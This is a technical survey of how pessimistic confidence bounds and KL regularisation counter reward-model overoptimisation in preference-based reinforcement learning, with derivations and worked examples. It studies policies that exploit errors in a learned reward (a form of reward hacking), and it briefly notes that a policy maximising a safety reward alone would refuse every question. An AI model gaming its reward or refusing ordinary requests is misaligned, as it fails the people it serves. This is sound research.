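# Pessimism and regularisation as responses to uncertain reward estimates in preference-based reinforcement learning

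## Learning rewards from comparisons, and where the estimates fail

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns high rewards. For many tasks, nobody can write down a rule for computing the reward. But people who could not grade summaries consistently on a scale of ten can often still tell which of two is better. In preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), developers collect comparisons between pairs of behaviours, fit a reward function to them, and then train a policy (a rule that gives each possible action a probability) to maximise the fitted reward. When people judge responses written by a language model, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, credit Paul Christiano and colleagues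 with popularising the approach in 2017, and OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper with setting out its standard form, in which developers fine-tune a model with supervised learning, train a reward model, and then optimise against that reward model.

The fitted reward is an estimate that is good where comparisons are plentiful and poor where they are scarce. A policy that maximises it drifts towards responses whose estimated rewards are too high. Researchers use two broad remedies, pessimism and regularisation. Pessimistic methods compare policies using a low but plausible value of each policy's reward instead of the best estimate. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective, most often on the policy's distance from the initial policy.

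### From comparisons to a reward

A preference dataset is a list of triples $(x, y^+, y^-)$: a prompt, the response that the annotator preferred, and the response that lost. Turning such a list into numbers takes an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all the work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method of ranking from paired comparisons:

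$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal reward each win half of their comparisons. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%.

The maximum-likelihood reward is the function under which the recorded choices are most probable. Finding it means minimising the loss

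$$\ell(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

In RLHF the reward function is a language model that outputs a single number and is fitted by gradient descent. Suppose annotators compare two responses $n$ times and the first wins a share $p$. The loss is lowest when the reward difference equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the standard error of that estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, so a pair with few comparisons has a wide margin of error. If one response wins every time, the maximum-likelihood difference is infinite, which theoretical papers avoid by bounding the rewards in advance.

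The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount $c(x)$ to all of those rewards leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. The reward of one response per prompt can therefore be set to zero without loss of generality. However, a method that uses the level has to fix it by convention. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024), for example, requires the average reward under some fixed policy to be zero.

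### From a reward to a policy

With a reward $r$ in hand, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the language model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the logarithm of $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the policies agree and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses that are rare under the reference. Xiong and colleagues argue that the penalty is useful in practice, apart from any doubt about the reward, because a policy that purely maximised a "safety" reward would tend to refuse every question, and a language model should also stay varied and fluent.

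This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big).$$

For a single prompt, substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r)$. The first term does not involve $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi = \pi_r$. The best policy is thus the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. If one response's reward exceeds another's by $\beta$, its odds against the other are $e$ (about 2.7) times what they were under the reference policy. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference, and as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest score. Many papers write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$, though Xiong and colleagues use $\eta$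 for $\beta$ itself. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible text, so developers approach the optimum with gradient methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the same formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model. This leaves a likelihood for the policy, and their method, DPO, uses it to fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The estimation problem remains, because a DPO policy carries an implicit reward. Xiong and colleagues argue informally that DPO would need data covering the whole space of prompts and responses to guarantee reaching the optimum.

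### What the data cover

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define offline reinforcement learning in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* as learning from a fixed set of past samples, with no further contact with the environment. An online learner gathers its own data as it goes. RLHF can be offline even though the policy writes new responses throughout training, because the reward model scores those responses and the developers learn nothing further about what people prefer. Training becomes online in this sense only when annotators compare some of the new responses and the developers refit the reward model. Xiong and colleagues cite the developers of Claude and Llama 2 as having done this about once a week. Online training tends to correct an overestimate, because the policy tries the response, annotators reject it and the estimate falls. Without new comparisons, an offline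 learner keeps the overestimate.

A small example with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose that one prompt has three possible responses, that the reference policy also produced the responses which annotators compared, and that the fitting gave these results:

| Response | Reference probability | Estimated reward | Standard error | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
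| B | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The error for B is zero because rewards are measured relative to B. Under the standard-error formula above, the error for A corresponds to about 500 comparisons and the error for C to five or six, which is too few for the formula to be reliable. A policy that maximises the estimated reward always answers C. Its estimated reward is 3 but its true reward is −1, while the untrained reference policy earns 0.50 × 1 + 0.49 × 0 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.49. Optimisation has therefore lowered the true reward, even though always answering A would have earned 1 and the data supported the estimate for A well.

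Coverage, or concentrability, is a measure of how well the data represent what a policy does. A common version takes the largest ratio of the policy's probabilities to those of the data:

- always answering A: 1 / 0.50 = 2
- always answering C: 1 / 0.01 = 100

Single-policy coverage requires a small ratio only for the policy we hope to match, here "always A". All-policy coverage requires a small ratio for every policy that training might produce, and here the largest ratio is 100. All-policy coverage is unattainable for language models, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length and almost all of them are missing from any dataset. Much of the theory concerns which algorithms work with only single-policy coverage.

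### Why maximising an estimate finds its errors

Choosing the response with the highest estimated reward can do harm even when the estimation errors average out to zero. If 100 responses all have a true reward of 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, all of it error. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. C is an example, since its true reward lies exactly two standard errors below its estimate. Normal errors would produce an overestimate at least that large about once in 44 tries. Among a thousand rarely seen responses, this should happen more than twenty times, and maximising estimated reward favours those responses.

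Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, put the point as a general inequality. Let $f$ be the true objective, $\hat f$ the estimate, $x^*$ the truly best choice and $\hat x$ the choice that maximises the estimate. Then

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \inf_x \Big\{\big[f(x^*) - f(x)\big] + \big[f(x) - \hat f(x)\big]\Big\} + \sup_x \big[\hat f(x) - f(x)\big].$$

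The first term is small if there is at least one good choice that the estimate does not undervalue by much. The second is small only if the estimate does not overvalue any choice by much, so a single large overestimate can lead to a poor choice. In the three-response example, the first term is 1 − 3 = −2 and the second is 3 − (−1) = 4, so the bound is 2, which equals the gap between A's true reward and C's. Buckman and colleagues also argue, but do not prove, that real problems tend to be close to this worst case, because good policies are rare and most policies are uncertain.

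For the KL-regularised objective Xiong and colleagues derive an equality. If $\hat\pi$ is the optimal policy for an estimated reward $\hat r$, and $\pi$ is any policy to compare it with, then

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r^* - \hat r\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\hat r - r^*\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\hat\pi)\big],$$

where $J$ is the true reward minus the KL penalty. The first expectation concerns responses that the comparison policy gives, and single-policy coverage keeps it small. The second is the troublesome one: it runs over the responses of the learned policy, and the errors in $\hat r$ helped to choose them. Suppose now that $\hat r$ never exceeds $r^*$. The second expectation cannot then be positive, and only the first still needs data. Most guarantees for pessimistic methods rest on this step.

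### Overoptimisation in language models

The standard measurement of this effect comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings to trace it would have cost too much, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the labels for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

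The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then declined even as the proxy score went on climbing. This pattern is overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that simple curves in $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ fitted the gold score, with coefficients $a$ and $b$ that depend on the proxy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

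Differentiating shows that the curves peak at $d = a/(2b)$ and $d = e^{a/b-1}$, beyond which further optimisation reduces true reward. The researchers chose the first curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The second curve cannot be right near the origin, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$ and so a gentler decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and above that more data helped. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Most runs used no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but not the gold score, so it acted much like stopping training early. They warned that this finding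 might be sensitive to their settings, and whether a KL penalty can be enough in principle is a separate question.

The optimiser's curse alone does not explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward still rises with the proxy score, by $\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})/(\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$ for each unit of proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy producing responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the policy may write absurdly long ones. They did not test this explanation separately, but it agrees with the three-response example, where the harm comes from an error that is far larger on the rare response than on the common ones. The experiments also use a gold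 model in place of annotators' choices, so they leave out any gap between what annotators choose and what people want.

Later studies are consistent with these findings and extend them. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) considered the amount of data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$ for $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The results closely followed the predicted growth in $M$, though for the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ fitted about as well.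 If this law holds, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

### Two remedies from offline reinforcement learning

Pessimism and regularisation both came to RLHF from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from logs of past actions and their numerical rewards. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) split the shortfall of any offline algorithm into an intrinsic uncertainty that no method can remove, an optimisation error, and a "spurious correlation" between the errors in the estimate and the policy chosen using it. The spurious correlation arises even in a bandit problem, a single choice with no later consequences, which is also the usual model of one response to one prompt. They proved that subtracting a penalty at least as large as the estimation error from the estimate eliminates this correlation.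 According to the review *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), the penalty in the simplest version is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times an action occurs in the data, and penalties that also account for the variance of the outcomes are less excessive.

Buckman and colleagues contrast that approach, which they call uncertainty-aware, with a "proximal" one that penalises a policy for departing from the policy behind the data. The KL penalty in RLHF is proximal in spirit, although their analysis uses a different distance, total variation. They showed that a proximal penalty is an uncertainty penalty with the crudest possible measure of uncertainty, one that ignores how much evidence has accumulated about each action. The penalty therefore doesn't shrink as data accumulate, and a proximal method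 may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. In their gridworld experiments, where they could count observations, the uncertainty-aware method did best. For neural networks playing simplified Atari games, they could run only proximal methods, because nobody knew how to compute a useful uncertainty for a network. They advised researchers not to concentrate on proximal methods, yet a proximal penalty became standard in RLHF. Four years after their paper, Mei and colleagues still described confidence intervals as extremely difficult to construct for neural networks, and harder still for large language models. Theorists can write these intervals down exactly when the reward is linear in known features.

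## Pessimistic maximum likelihood for linear rewards

A reward is linear when it is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and the response. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a pessimistic algorithm for this case that needs only single-policy coverage. The algorithm fits the maximum-likelihood reward, builds a confidence set around it, and picks the policy whose lowest value over the rewards in that set is highest. Xiong and colleagues credit Zhu, Jordan and Jiao with starting the theoretical study of offline RLHF.

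### The confidence ellipsoid

The reward is $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a vector of $d$ known features and $\theta$ is a vector of $d$ unknown weights. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues intend the features to be the numbers that a pretrained network computes just before its last layer. They assume that the feature vector has length at most $L$ and the weight vector has length at most $B$.

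Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison carries information about $\theta$ only through the difference between the two responses' features, $z_i = \phi(x_i,y_i^+) - \phi(x_i,y_i^-)$. The covariance matrix of these differences therefore records what the $n$ comparisons tested:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top.$$

If the compared responses often differ in some feature, $\Sigma$ is large in that direction. It is zero in any direction in which they never differ. With the notation $\|u\|_A = \sqrt{u^\top A u}$, Zhu and colleagues show that the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

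$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; w, \qquad w = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

Here $C$ is a universal constant, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible when some direction has no data. The number $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the permitted reward differences. If the differences can reach 3, then $1/\gamma = 2 + e^{3} + e^{-3}$, or about 22. This factor is large because an annotator who nearly always prefers one response reveals little about how much better it is.

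The confidence set is the ellipsoid of weights around $\hat\theta$ that satisfy this inequality. It is narrow in directions that many comparisons cover and long in the others.

### The lowest value in the ellipsoid

Let $\bar\phi(\pi)$ be the average feature vector of the responses that a policy gives. Its pessimistic value is the lowest average reward that any weights in the ellipsoid assign to it, measured from a fixed reference vector $v$:

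$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta \in \text{ellipsoid}} \theta^\top(\bar\phi(\pi)-v) = \hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi(\pi)-v) \;-\; w\,\|\bar\phi(\pi)-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The minimum has a formula because the reward is linear in $\theta$. Any point in the ellipsoid equals $\hat\theta + (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}u$ for some $u$ of length at most $w$. This change of variable turns the ellipsoid into a ball, where a linear function is lowest at the boundary point in the direction opposite its gradient. Zhu and colleagues also limit the set to weights of length at most $B$. When that limit excludes the ellipsoid's minimiser, the formula gives a number below the true minimum, which is still a valid lower bound.

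The computation requires one matrix inverse, which takes about $d^3$ operations per dataset, and one norm, which takes about $d^2$ operations for each new feature vector. With 4,096 features, a common width for a model of seven billion parameters, the matrix has 17 million entries and takes little compute to invert. A matrix over all seven billion parameters would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

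The norm behaves like a standard error. Suppose that each response has its own feature, that $\lambda$ is zero, and that annotators compared response $a$ with a common baseline $n_a$ times. The norm for $a$ is then $\sqrt{n/n_a}$, and since $w$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_a}$. This is the count-based penalty of offline reinforcement learning. Shared features extend this penalty to responses that are not in the data but resemble some that are.

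### Why the reference vector matters

Comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, so a penalty on the uncertainty of a response's whole reward includes uncertainty that is irrelevant to the choice. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). These differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives no information about the first. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the norm for (1, 1) grows without limit if $v = 0$ but never exceeds 1 if $v = (1, 0)$.

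Subtracting $v$ does not change which policy maximises the estimated reward, since it shifts the estimate for every response by the same amount. But it changes the penalty, so it can change which policy is the pessimistic choice. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data. Xiong and colleagues use the average feature vector of an available policy, typically the reference policy.

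### The guarantee

Zhu and colleagues define suboptimality as the gap in average true reward, with no KL term, between the best policy $\pi^*$ and the learned policy $\hat\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{suboptimality} \;\le\; 2w\,\|\bar\phi(\pi^*)-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

With $d$ features, $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\lambda$, the bound grows as $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the norm, which is the coverage factor. The best policy is the only policy whose features enter this factor, and the bound still holds if any other comparison policy replaces it on both sides.

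The proof uses the argument already described for estimates that never exceed the true reward. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, $\hat J$ cannot overvalue the learned policy. The learned policy then falls short of the best policy by at most the amount by which $\hat J$ undervalues the best policy, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains in general terms. Here that underestimate is at most twice the penalty.

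Zhu and colleagues also prove that the rate is the best possible. With more than six features and enough data, there is a feature map for which every algorithm loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem with a coverage factor of at most $\Lambda$. This matches the upper bound when the range of rewards is fixed, because the factor $1/\gamma$, which appears only in the upper bound, is then a constant.

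The bound gives only a weak numerical guarantee at realistic sizes. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and reward differences of up to 3, the width $w$ is about 4.5 even if $C$ is 1, so the bound is informative only if the coverage factor is well below one. The form of the penalty is more useful, because it determines how heavily to mark down one response relative to another.

### How the maximum-likelihood policy fails

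Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the policy that maximises the maximum-likelihood reward goes wrong however much data arrives. It has one prompt and four responses. The first feature costs one point of true reward and the second adds a tenth of a point. (A third coordinate in the original affects no reward.)

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
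| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Annotators compare responses 1 and 2 in all but one of the $n$ comparisons. These two responses share the first feature, so comparing them gives a precise estimate of the second feature's weight. Only the remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, gives information about the first feature's weight. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator picks the worse response, 2, with probability 0.27. The fitted weight of the first feature is then positive, and the greedy policy chooses response 1 or 2, whose reward is at least one point lower than that of response 4. With many comparisons, the expected loss is therefore about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues use a more conservative bound and prove a loss of at least 0.1, however often annotators compare responses 1 and 2.

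With response 3 as the reference, the pessimistic policy avoids the trap. The penalty on response 4 is close to $w$ and shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The penalty on responses 1 and 2 is about $w\sqrt n$, which doesn't shrink as $n$ grows and exceeds any reward the model permits. The policy therefore chooses response 3, losing a tenth of a point, until the data are good enough to establish that response 4 is better.

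Zhu and colleagues simulated this case with 100 repetitions at each sample size. As $n$ grew from 10 to 500, the loss of the pessimistic policy shrank, while the greedy policy continued to perform poorly. The maximum-likelihood weights still converged in the norm weighted by $\Sigma$, because that norm gives the squared error on the first feature a weight of only $1/n$. A reward model can therefore look accurate on comparisons like those in its training data even when the policy derived from it performs poorly.

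### A penalty on each response or on the whole policy

The counterexample concerns a policy that maximises the estimated reward outright. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that developers instead use the reward to fine-tune an existing model. Xiong and colleagues bring the theory closer to this practice by adding the KL penalty, and they offer two ways to include pessimism. In the notation used so far, the algorithm maximises one of these objectives:

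$$\text{whole policy:}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - w\,\|\bar\phi(\pi)-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

$$\text{each response:}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\hat r(x,y) - w\,\|\phi(x,y)-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

In both cases, Xiong and colleagues bound the suboptimality, which now includes the KL penalty, by twice the uncertainty penalty of the comparison policy. The per-response bound also subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the comparison policy from the learned one.

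By Jensen's inequality, the whole-policy penalty is never larger than the average of the per-response penalties, because errors on different responses partly cancel. Suppose a policy gives one response to each of 100 prompts, and the reward estimates have independent errors with standard error 1. The standard error of the average reward is 0.1, so with widths of two standard errors the whole-policy penalty is 0.2, while the average per-response penalty is 2. If $v$ is the reference policy's average feature vector, the whole-policy version also gives the reference policy no penalty, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the reference policy, whatever the data cover.

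Xiong and colleagues see the per-response version's advantage as computational. Its penalised reward is an ordinary reward function, so developers can give it to PPO unchanged. The other version's penalty is the norm of an average, which cannot be split into a separate reward for each response.

### The three-response example

In the three-response example, suppose that annotators compared A and C only with B, and that B is the reference point. With widths of two standard errors, the lower bounds are 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for A, 0 for B and 3 − 4 = −1 for C. The pessimistic policy always answers A and earns the best possible reward, 1. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.25 spreads the probability as follows:

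| | Reference policy | Penalty on each response | Penalty on the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.03 |
| True reward | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The whole-policy penalty leaves some probability on C because the variances of independent errors add. Giving C a probability of 3% raises the standard error of the policy's average reward only from about 0.09 to 0.11, while raising the estimated reward by 0.09. The tighter bound therefore does not guarantee a higher true reward in a particular case.

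The reference point matters here too. If rewards are measured from C, the lower bound of C is 0 by definition. A's lower bound is about −6, which is its estimated disadvantage of −2 minus two standard errors of the difference, and B's is −7. The pessimistic policy would then always choose C, the worst response. The theorem still holds, but its bound on the loss is 8, while the actual loss is 2. If rewards are instead measured from the reference policy's average features, the pessimistic policy chooses A again.

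The width in the theorem is much larger than the conventional two standard errors. With $C = 1$, 95% confidence and reward differences of up to 3, it gives A a lower bound of about −1.2, so the policy would always answer B and earn less than the untrained reference policy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead derives a lower confidence bound from the estimate's large-sample distribution and uses it to choose among n sampled responses. Large-sample widths are generally tighter than finite-sample ones, but their stated confidence is only approximate, and it is unreliable for a response with as few comparisons as response C.

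### Several time steps

When a task takes several steps, each action also affects which situations follow. To learn from comparisons of whole trajectories, Zhu and colleagues add up the features along each one and assume that the transition probabilities are known. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, learn from a record of one person's choices instead of pairwise comparisons. They assume that the person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. They infer these values from the choices, then infer the reward at each step from the values.

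They then use pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as the inverse of the optimism common in online learning, where the learner adds a bonus for uncertainty. At each step, the value of an action is its estimated reward plus the estimated value of the next state, minus a penalty of the same matrix-norm form, which must cover errors in both estimates. Since the next state's value already includes the penalties for later steps, penalties accumulate along a path through poorly recorded states.

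Li and colleagues need the data to cover only the optimal policy. Their bound on suboptimality, again without a KL term, falls as $1/\sqrt n$ but contains a factor of $e^H$ for $H$ steps, which is about 22,000 for ten steps. The factor comes from inferring values from choices, and they leave open whether a better analysis could reduce it.

### When the features change during training

The main objection to applying this theory to language models is that their features are not fixed. Developers usually train the whole reward network, so $\phi$ changes during training on the comparisons. The matrix $\Sigma$ then describes features that the final model no longer uses, and the bound is no longer justified. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT's reward training also adjusted the features, and they list valid bounds for slowly changing features as an open problem.

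The error bound extends to nonlinear rewards, with gradients in place of features. The width of the confidence set then includes a term proportional to the reward's curvature in its parameters. This term does not vanish as $n$ grows, so the confidence set never shrinks below a certain size, however many comparisons annotators add. For a linear reward, the curvature is zero and the extended bound reduces to the original.

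Developers can make the model linear again by training the reward network as usual, freezing everything below the last layer, and refitting only the final weights. The frozen network supplies $\phi$, so the ellipsoid can be computed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) still relies on a fixed encoder of this kind to relate its regulariser to pessimism, and work on Bayesian last layers applies the idea to language models.

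Freezing the features restores the guarantee only approximately. The true reward may not be linear in the learned features, and more data for the last layer cannot correct that. The same comparisons may also have been used both to learn the features and to fit the last layer, in which case the ellipsoid leaves out the uncertainty about the features. Reserving some comparisons for the final fit removes this second problem but makes the sample for that fit smaller.

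Uncertainty can also be estimated without the matrix. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) bases the penalty on a network's prediction error, which should be larger on unfamiliar responses. For linear rewards and normally distributed features, it proves that choosing the best of N responses by the penalised score beats choosing by the estimated reward, by a margin of at least the order of $\sqrt{\log N}$. The theorem assumes that the learned reward is wrong only in irrelevant directions, so it covers the harm from spurious features but not ordinary estimation error, which the ellipsoid covers. If the reward class is not linear, a confidence set still exists in principle, but finding the lowest value within it no longer reduces to a formula.

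## Confidence sets over general reward functions, and why they are hard to compute

The ellipsoid works only for linear rewards, but every reward function assigns a probability to the recorded comparisons, and this probability can define a confidence set. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses such a set in a pessimistic algorithm called FREEHAND. FREEHAND allows reward functions of any form, including neural networks, and needs data that cover only one good policy. Nobody knows how to run it efficiently with neural networks.

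### Rewards that fit almost as well as the best

FREEHAND learns from comparisons between trajectories. A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. For a language model, it is a prompt with a complete response. The reward $r(\tau)$ may depend on the trajectory as a whole and need not be a sum over steps. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of reward functions under consideration, $\ell$ the Bradley-Terry loss and $\hat r$ the maximum-likelihood reward. The confidence set is

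$$\mathcal{R} = \big\{\, r \in \mathcal{G} : \ell(r) \le \ell(\hat r) + \zeta \,\big\}.$$

Under every reward in the set, the recorded comparisons are at least $e^{-\zeta}$ times as probable as under $\hat r$, which is 14% when $\zeta = 2$. The set shrinks as data accumulate even if $\zeta$ stays fixed, because the loss is a sum over comparisons. Suppose annotators prefer one response 73% of the time and a reward function predicts 60%. That function's loss exceeds the true reward's by about 0.038 per comparison on average, so about 53 comparisons are enough to exclude it when $\zeta = 2$.

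If the class contains $M$ functions, setting $\zeta = \log(M/\delta)$ keeps the true reward in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. For any wrong reward, the probability it gives to the data divided by the probability the true reward gives has an average of 1 over all the datasets that annotators might produce. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/M$, so the chance that it does so for at least one wrong reward is at most $\delta$. A million functions and 95% confidence give a $\zeta$ of about 17. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues replace $M$ with the bracketing number $\mathcal{N}(1/n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and multiply the logarithm by a universal constant. The bracketing number is the number of pairs of upper and lower bounds, at most $1/n$ apart, needed to enclose the preference probabilities of every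 reward in the class.

FREEHAND then chooses the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[r(\tau)] \Big).$$

Here $\mu$ is a reference distribution of trajectories, and Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that produced the data. We must subtract the expected reward under $\mu$ because, as in the linear case, comparisons identify only differences in reward.

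### The three-response example

In the three-response example, near its minimum the loss is approximately quadratic, so the set with $\zeta = 2$ contains the rewards that satisfy

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(r_A-1)^2}{0.1^2} + \frac{(r_C-3)^2}{2^2}\right] \le 2.$$

This set is an ellipse that extends two standard errors in each direction, from 0.8 to 1.2 for A and from −1 to 7 for C. With two unknown rewards, its confidence level is about 86%, and a level of 95% would require $\zeta = 3$. The gains below are relative to the reference policy, and the last two columns give the reward in the set that is least favourable to each policy.

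| Policy | Estimated gain | Guaranteed gain | True gain | Least favourable $r_A$ | Least favourable $r_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 4.49 |
| Always B | −0.53 | −0.64 | −0.49 | 1.19 | 4.49 |
| Always C | 2.47 | −1.49 | −1.49 | 1.01 | −1.00 |

"Always A" has the highest guaranteed gain of the three. Its worst case is that C is excellent, because the reference policy answers C one time in a hundred and "always A" never does. The worst case for "always C" is that C is bad. FREEHAND also searches over policies that mix responses, and the best of these answers A 97.5% of the time and C 2.5%. It has a guaranteed gain of 0.41 and a true reward of 0.95, slightly less than the 1 that "always A" earns.

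The quadratic approximation is rough for C. With only five or six comparisons, the exact likelihood is lopsided, and a set based on it would include rewards for C from roughly 0.3 to 12. The guaranteed gain of "always C" would then be about −0.2, still well below that of "always A", but the true reward of C would lie outside the set.

### The guarantee

Zhan and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to the class $\mathcal{G}$ and that every reward in the class lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$. They compare the learned policy with any target policy $\pi$, and measure suboptimality by average true reward, without a KL term. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

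$$\text{suboptimality} \;\le\; C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log\big(\mathcal{N}(1/n)/\delta\big)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a universal constant. To come within $\epsilon$ of the target, FREEHAND thus needs about $C^2\kappa^2\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, and halving the error takes four times as many.

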